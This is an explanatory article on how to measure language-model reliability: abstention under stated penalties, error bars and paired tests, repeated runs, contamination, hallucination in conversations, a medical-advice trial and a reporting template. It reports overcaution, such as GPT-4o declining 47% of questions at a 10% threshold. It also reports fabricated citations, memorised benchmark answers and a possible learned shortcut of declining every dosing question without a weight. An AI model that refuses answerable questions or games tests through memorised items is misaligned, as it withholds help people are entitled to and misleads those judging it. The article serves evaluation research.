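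When the researchers afterwards applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. None scored above zero, so declining every question would still have been the best policy. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their uncertainty but don't act on it. On these questions, many of the models also estimated it poorly. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% confidence on average, with a calibration error of about 50 percentage points.

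The prompt may have contributed to the low abstention rate. It listed the points for each outcome, including "ABSTAIN", but then included an instruction to provide the best answer, which could be interpreted as requiring an answer. Adding an instruction to use confidence when deciding made almost no difference, but that version still included the request for a best answer.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that larger models respond much more clearly to a stated threshold. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice and stated thresholds from 0 to 100%. They told the models to silently estimate their chance of being right and to choose "5", the option to abstain, if it was below the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when it had been less confident about the question beforehand.

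GPT-4o was also far too cautious. At a threshold of 46%, it declined about half the time when it was 80% confident. At a threshold of 10%, it declined 47% of the questions, according to Moon, although a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a stated threshold, but not that it would respond to a wording that hadn't been selected to produce that behavior.

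The study also altered Gemma's internal activations to make it more or less confident, which moved its abstention rate between 7% and 66.5%. This supports the claim that confidence affects whether the model abstains. But the researchers built the "confidence" direction partly from how strongly the model favoured the option to abstain, so they may have changed that preference directly.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) stated a reward for saying "I don't know" as well as a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns *g*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *g*)/2. The table gives the share of 14,267 PopQA questions that each of two models answered. The thresholds are calculated from the formula.

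| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 50% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% | 61% |

Mentioning a small reward lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage by 16 points. Quadrupling that reward lowered it by only 4 more points, even though the implied threshold rose from 60% to 90%. GPT-4o mini hardly reacted to the size of the reward.

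Extreme penalties and rewards also had odd effects. Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each abstention to see which errors the model had avoided. When abstaining earned 0.4 points, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its wrong answers with a penalty of 1 point per error and 47% with a penalty of 100. When abstaining earned 40 points and the penalty was 1, it withheld 78% of its wrong answers. It should have abstained every time in that case, because abstaining earned 40 times as much as a correct answer.

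Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining matters much more than the penalty. For rewards between 0.2 and 0.8, the size of the reward seems to matter less than whether the prompt offers one. Other parts of the prompt had larger effects. The full I-CALM prompt adds principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, and asks for a confidence figure. Removing the request for a confidence figure cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25%.

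### Model size and wording

All five studies found that models depart from the stated rule. When researchers varied the rule's wording, the wording often mattered more than the number in the rule. The studies disagree about whether the number matters at all, and model size probably explains part of the disagreement. Moon tested the final versions of the four small models on questions from a cleaned-up SimpleQA, using the same rule as Kalai and colleagues. None of them abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the leading models generally did. In three families of open models, the larger model also responded more to the number when Moon supplied the probability.

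Model size can't explain all the differences in how models respond to penalties. A large DeepSeek model took account of the threshold in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, but a later model from the same family barely reacted to penalties in RiskEval. The instructions were very different. The prompt in *Causal Evidence* stated the threshold and told the model to compare its confidence with it. RiskEval and I-CALM stated only the points, so a model first had to work out when answering would score better on average than abstaining. A model could fail at that calculation and still follow a threshold it was given.

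Kalai and colleagues report that, in a small comparison, stating a penalty for wrong answers instead of credit for abstaining made little difference, but this may not hold for weaker models. The studies also used different questions, ranging from multiple-choice questions about facts to some of the hardest exam questions available. None of the studies includes the leading models of late 2026, which may follow stated penalties better.

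A more direct comparison would use the same models and questions, and state the rule as a threshold in one version and as points in another. A third version should state no rule, and all three should name the same abstention reply. Comparing the third version with the other two would show how much abstention comes from the rule, and varying the number in the rule would show whether the model is using it.

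## Sample sizes, repeated runs and limits on what a result shows

The tester has to decide how many items to use and how many times to run each one. A test that is too small can miss a real effect or make a chance difference look real. Even a precise result may apply only to the prompt, reasoning setting or kind of question tested.

### How uncertain a rate is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* independent items right, the standard error (roughly, how much that share would vary from one sample to another) is

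√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share. The table gives the results for a share of 50%, where the interval is widest.

| Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 6.1 points | 38–62% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 45–55% |
| 1,200 | 1.4 points | 47–53% |

The smallest of these sample sizes is for the validated medical set in the study by Bedi and colleagues. The other two are the numbers of questions per dataset that CLEAR used for OpenAI's models and for open models. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many items.

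The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model got all 68 items right, its standard error would be zero, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For 68 out of 68, it runs from about 95% to 100%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that includes this interval.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but five versions of one dosing question are closer to one item than to five. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62. A tester with several versions of each item should therefore treat them as a group when calculating the uncertainty.

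### Comparing the same items before and after

Suppose a model answers 400 items in their original form and again after an alteration that shouldn't change the answers.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 280 | 40 | 320 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. If the tester treats these as two separate averages, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. The 95% interval then runs from a fall of 10.8 points to a rise of 0.8, so the test would be inconclusive.

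McNemar's test looks only at the 60 items whose result changed. If the alteration had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then happen about 1.4% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence of a real fall. With *b* items going from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the standard error of the average change is

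√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

or 1.9 points here. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 8.8 points to a fall of 1.2.

Pairing helps because the same items tend to be hard in both versions. If the model's results on the two versions had been unrelated, about 80 items would have gone from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, and the paired and separate standard errors would have been the same.

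Some leaderboards use a cruder rule. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, one model counts as significantly better than another only if its whole 95% interval lies above the other's. In the example, the intervals (76–84% and 71–79%) overlap, so this rule would miss the drop that McNemar's test detects.

A paired test needs the number of answers that changed in each direction, which totals don't show. DeepSeek-R1 got six fewer of the 68 validated medical questions right when "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option. If six answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 3% of the time. If eight went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, it would happen 11% of the time.

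The tester can also calculate in advance how many items a test needs. If about 15% of items change in either direction, as in the example, a paired test needs about 460 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall. A comparison of separate averages would need about 1,090 items in each version. Detecting a 2-point fall would take about 2,900 items even with the paired test.

Testing many models and alterations also raises the chance of a false positive. Five models and four alterations give 20 comparisons, and if no alteration had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5% cut-off would be about 64% (assuming the comparisons are independent). Holm's method corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Chandrahas applied it to the published MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring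 models in the ranking weren't significant, even with 14,042 questions. A paired test might have confirmed some of those three gaps, but he couldn't run one because results for individual questions weren't public.

### Running each item more than once

Repeated runs make an average score more precise, but there is a limit. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

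If a tester is limited to 1,200 responses from that model, using 1,200 items once each gives a standard error of 1.4 points, while using 300 items four times each gives 2.0. More items are therefore better for estimating average accuracy. Repeats are worthwhile when the tester wants to know whether the model answers an item correctly every time.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the score itself. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. With normal sampling, it averages 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, and its score rises to 75%.

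A strict count, such as the share of items answered correctly on every run, should appear beside the average score. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis test correctly on all five attempts. This could happen if the model had about a 91% chance of success on every attempt at every question, or if it always answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and always failed the rest. The average score would be about 91% in the first case and 62.5% in the second.

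### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of easy questions that leading models ought to get right every time. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related tasks (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). In one task, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

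The researchers tested 18 models. The top five got 96–98% of single attempts right, and each succeeded at least once in every family. But they averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, which requires consistent success across a family, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A simple calculation predicts much of this fall. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each of four prompts, its chance of getting all four right is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%. This assumes that every prompt is equally hard and that failing one doesn't make failing another more likely. Real failures tend to cluster, since a model that misreads one neon sign may well misread a similar one. Clustering would raise the share of families the model gets entirely right, up to 97% if it failed either every prompt in a family or none.

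It is therefore odd that the observed figure, 85.8%, is below 88.5%. The measure can't be based on one attempt at each prompt, because a model that fails 4% of single attempts could have failures in at most 16% of families, or 18% allowing for rounding, and the lowest of the top five fell short on 19.5%. The measure must require more than four successes per family, which fits Kelly and colleagues' description of testing consistency over repeated runs as well as related prompts. If it requires four successes on each of the four prompts, independence would predict 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, so the observed 85.8% would mean that failures are heavily clustered.

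Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. These failures may matter less to someone choosing a model to process typed forms than to someone who wants it to read photographs of medicine labels.

The benchmark deliberately concentrates on weaknesses, so its scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and then built the families from these prompts. With only 136 families, a score of 86% has an interval of about 6 points either way. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months, and invites the public to submit questions that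 current models still get wrong.

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, people scored the replies for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were reliable on many of them, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions.

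TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok that began in mid-July 2026. Some answers changed between days. The models were asked when England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several models said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others, so a tester who asked only once could have recorded either answer.

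Some of this change is not random. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its articles on them. Some models gave corrected answers days later, often citing those articles. A chatbot that searches the web may also find different pages each day, and its developer may update it without notice. A tester can separate these causes from ordinary randomness by asking each question several times on the same day and comparing the variation within a day with the variation between days.

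Recording the exact model also helps. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which ten identical prompts sometimes produced five answers of "true" and five of "false". The article refers only to "ChatGPT", a name that has covered many models, so a reader can't tell which one was inconsistent.

### Memorised items and familiar tricks

Public test questions often end up in models' training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flagged 13.8% of MMLU's questions as contaminated in this way. Changing the surface form of questions lowered accuracy by an average of 7 points across six models, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics.

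The paper treats the fall in scores as direct evidence that models rely on familiar wording, which is plausible, but faulty paraphrases can also lower scores. The share of flagged questions was higher in science and maths subjects, at 18.1%, yet scores fell most in law and ethics. A third method found signs of memorisation in 72.5% of questions, over five times the share flagged by the first, so the estimate of contamination depends heavily on the detection method.

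If a model has memorised the answers to the original items in a before-and-after test but not to the altered versions, its original score is too high and the fall looks too large. A tester can check for this by writing new items of the same kind and difficulty and seeing whether the score falls by a similar amount when they are altered. Keeping some items private also helps. Scale AI holds back a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam to measure overfitting to the public ones, and Google DeepMind released only about a fifth of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam.

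A model can also learn what altered items look like without memorising any of them. If its training included many dosing questions with the weight removed, it might learn to decline every dosing question that doesn't give a weight. It would do well on a test that removes weights but wrongly decline a question about an adult medicine with a fixed dose. A test would reveal this shortcut if it included fixed-dose questions, or an alteration the developer is unlikely to have seen, such as removing a syrup's concentration when the question asks for a volume.

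### Prompts, settings and people

More runs of one prompt make the result for that prompt more precise, but they don't show how the model would respond to a different prompt. A tester can write several reasonable prompts in advance, use all of them and report the range of scores. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt after seeing the results would make the model look better than it is, especially if the tester did this for only one of the models being compared.

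Different reasoning settings and missing tasks can also make a comparison uneven. IBTimes UK describes one in which OpenAI ran GPT-6.2 Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting. Astra's score covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that had used a fallback model. Astra led by 5.5 points. The nine tasks alone are unlikely to explain that lead, since Astra would need to have scored about 69 points above its overall average on them. A better comparison would use the same 113 tasks for both models and report the cost and amount of reasoning for each.

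Human results can show whether an altered item is hard for people too or only for models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes one source of these results, ReliabilityBench, for which 189 people in the US and Britain answered questions in areas such as simple arithmetic, geography and science. The version in the paper has 401 questions with 27 prompt variations each. The dataset contains no information about individual participants, so researchers can't use it to compare a model with, for example, only those who studied science.

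The right comparison group depends on how the system will be used. A tool that helps radiologists should be compared with radiologists working on the same cases, as in RadLE 2.0. A public chatbot should probably be compared with members of the public using whatever they would use without it.

### Open-ended conversations

Multiple-choice tests can't show what a model does without a list of answers to choose from. In *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model, playing the user, asked follow-up questions, so that each conversation had three turns. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims, except in programming, where the researchers checked for made-up packages and functions.

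For the three subjects with citations, a judge model picked out individual claims, searched the web and read the cited sources where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of these subjects and checked up to five claims per reply. They used all 200 programming questions.

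Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates were 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. A true claim with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination, so these rates are not the share of claims that were false. Citing exact sources from memory is also hard. Most failures concerned what a source contained rather than whether it existed.

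In the subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later, so part of the rise probably came from models repeating their own mistakes. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the questions became narrower. A single-turn test would miss both effects. But the follow-up questions depended on each model's earlier replies, so the models didn't face exactly the same test after the first turn.

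More reasoning didn't have a steady effect either. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at 45–46% at every setting. Each figure comes from up to 1,500 claims, drawn from only 100 conversations. If the claims were independent, the interval would be about 2 points either way. If claims in the same conversation tended to be right or wrong together, it would be closer to 9 points, so GPT-5.2's rise between low and medium effort may be chance.

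The study also tested abstention with a separate set of 350 short questions. Models often declined to answer about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but were more likely to guess about real, obscure ones. A test that uses only invented names would therefore make models look more cautious than they are with obscure facts. Models also declined far more often in these short answers than in the study's long answers, so an abstention rate from a short-answer test may not apply to essays or advice.

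All these results depend on the judge. On more than 120 claims from ten replies, its verdicts matched people's 97.0% of the time on whether a source was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

### Medical advice to the public

A randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested whether a model's medical knowledge helps the people who use it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the design. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital. Some used a language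 model, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 1,298 participants in Britain, ten scenarios and three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R).

| | Identified relevant conditions | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

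People who used the models did no better than the control group. A benchmark that gave the models the full scenarios and asked for the condition would not have shown this gap of more than 60 points. Conversation wasn't the only problem, though, because the models chose the right action only slightly more than half the time even with the full scenarios.

Part of the gap resembles the earlier tests with missing facts. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an article from The New York Times, reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to arise because participants left out information. One person mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Bean argued that models share the responsibility, because a doctor would have asked for the missing details. Reuters says the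 team studied roughly 30 conversations closely. If the estimate of one half comes from those conversations, it is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

Small differences in wording mattered too. According to the Reuters report, two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain, including a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a bad headache. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was advised to go to hospital, while the one who wrote "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room.

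The trial used invented cases, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. The models are also old. OpenAI told The New York Times that it had retired its model from the study and that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The numbers may therefore no longer hold, but checking them would take another trial with real users, not just a newer model's exam score.

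### Agents

An agent can fail a task even if it would do well on each step as a separate question. If a task has 20 steps and the agent has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it completes all 20 without a mistake only 67% of the time. The actual success rate may be higher, because agents can notice and correct errors, or lower, because an early mistake can make later steps harder.

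A multiple-choice abstention test doesn't cover the decisions an agent makes when information is missing, such as whether to search for it or ask the user. It is still an inexpensive way to find weaknesses, but a company that plans to deploy an agent should remove facts from its own tasks and check what the agent does.

### A reporting template

The template below covers a hypothetical test of 400 dosing questions, each with an intact version and one without the patient's weight. The outcome counts come from the first of five runs.

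| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, test dates, reasoning setting, temperature and tools | Version of 3 November 2026; tested 1–5 December; high reasoning; default temperature; no tools |
| Items | Source, number and whether they are public | 400 new, unpublished questions |
| Alterations | What changed and how many versions each item has | Weight removed; two versions per item |
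| Validation | Who checked the items and how many they rejected | Two pharmacists solved all 431 drafts without the answer key and rejected 31 |
| Prompt and abstention wording | Full text, including any penalty | "If you can't work out the dose, say so"; no stated penalty |
| Grading | Method and both kinds of judge error | On 200 human-labelled replies, the judge recognised 96% of abstentions and counted 2% of answers as abstentions |
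| Outcome counts | Right, wrong and declined for each version | Intact: 320 right, 40 wrong, 40 declined. Weight removed: 260 declined, 140 gave a dose |
| Several penalties | Score on intact items per 100 questions | 80 at *L* = 0, 70 at *L* = 1, 50 at *L* = 3, −10 at *L* = 9 |
| Intervals | 95% interval for each main rate | Right on intact items: 76–84%. Declined without the weight: 60–70% |
| Paired result | Items on which the model handled both versions correctly | 215 of 400 |
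| Repeats | Number of runs and the share right every time | Five runs; 272 of 400 intact items right on all five |
| Human comparison | Who took the test and under what conditions | 20 pharmacists; same questions and instructions |

The tester should also publish a file with the result for every item, version and run, withholding the text of any private questions. Other researchers can then calculate their own intervals and run paired tests against models released after the test.
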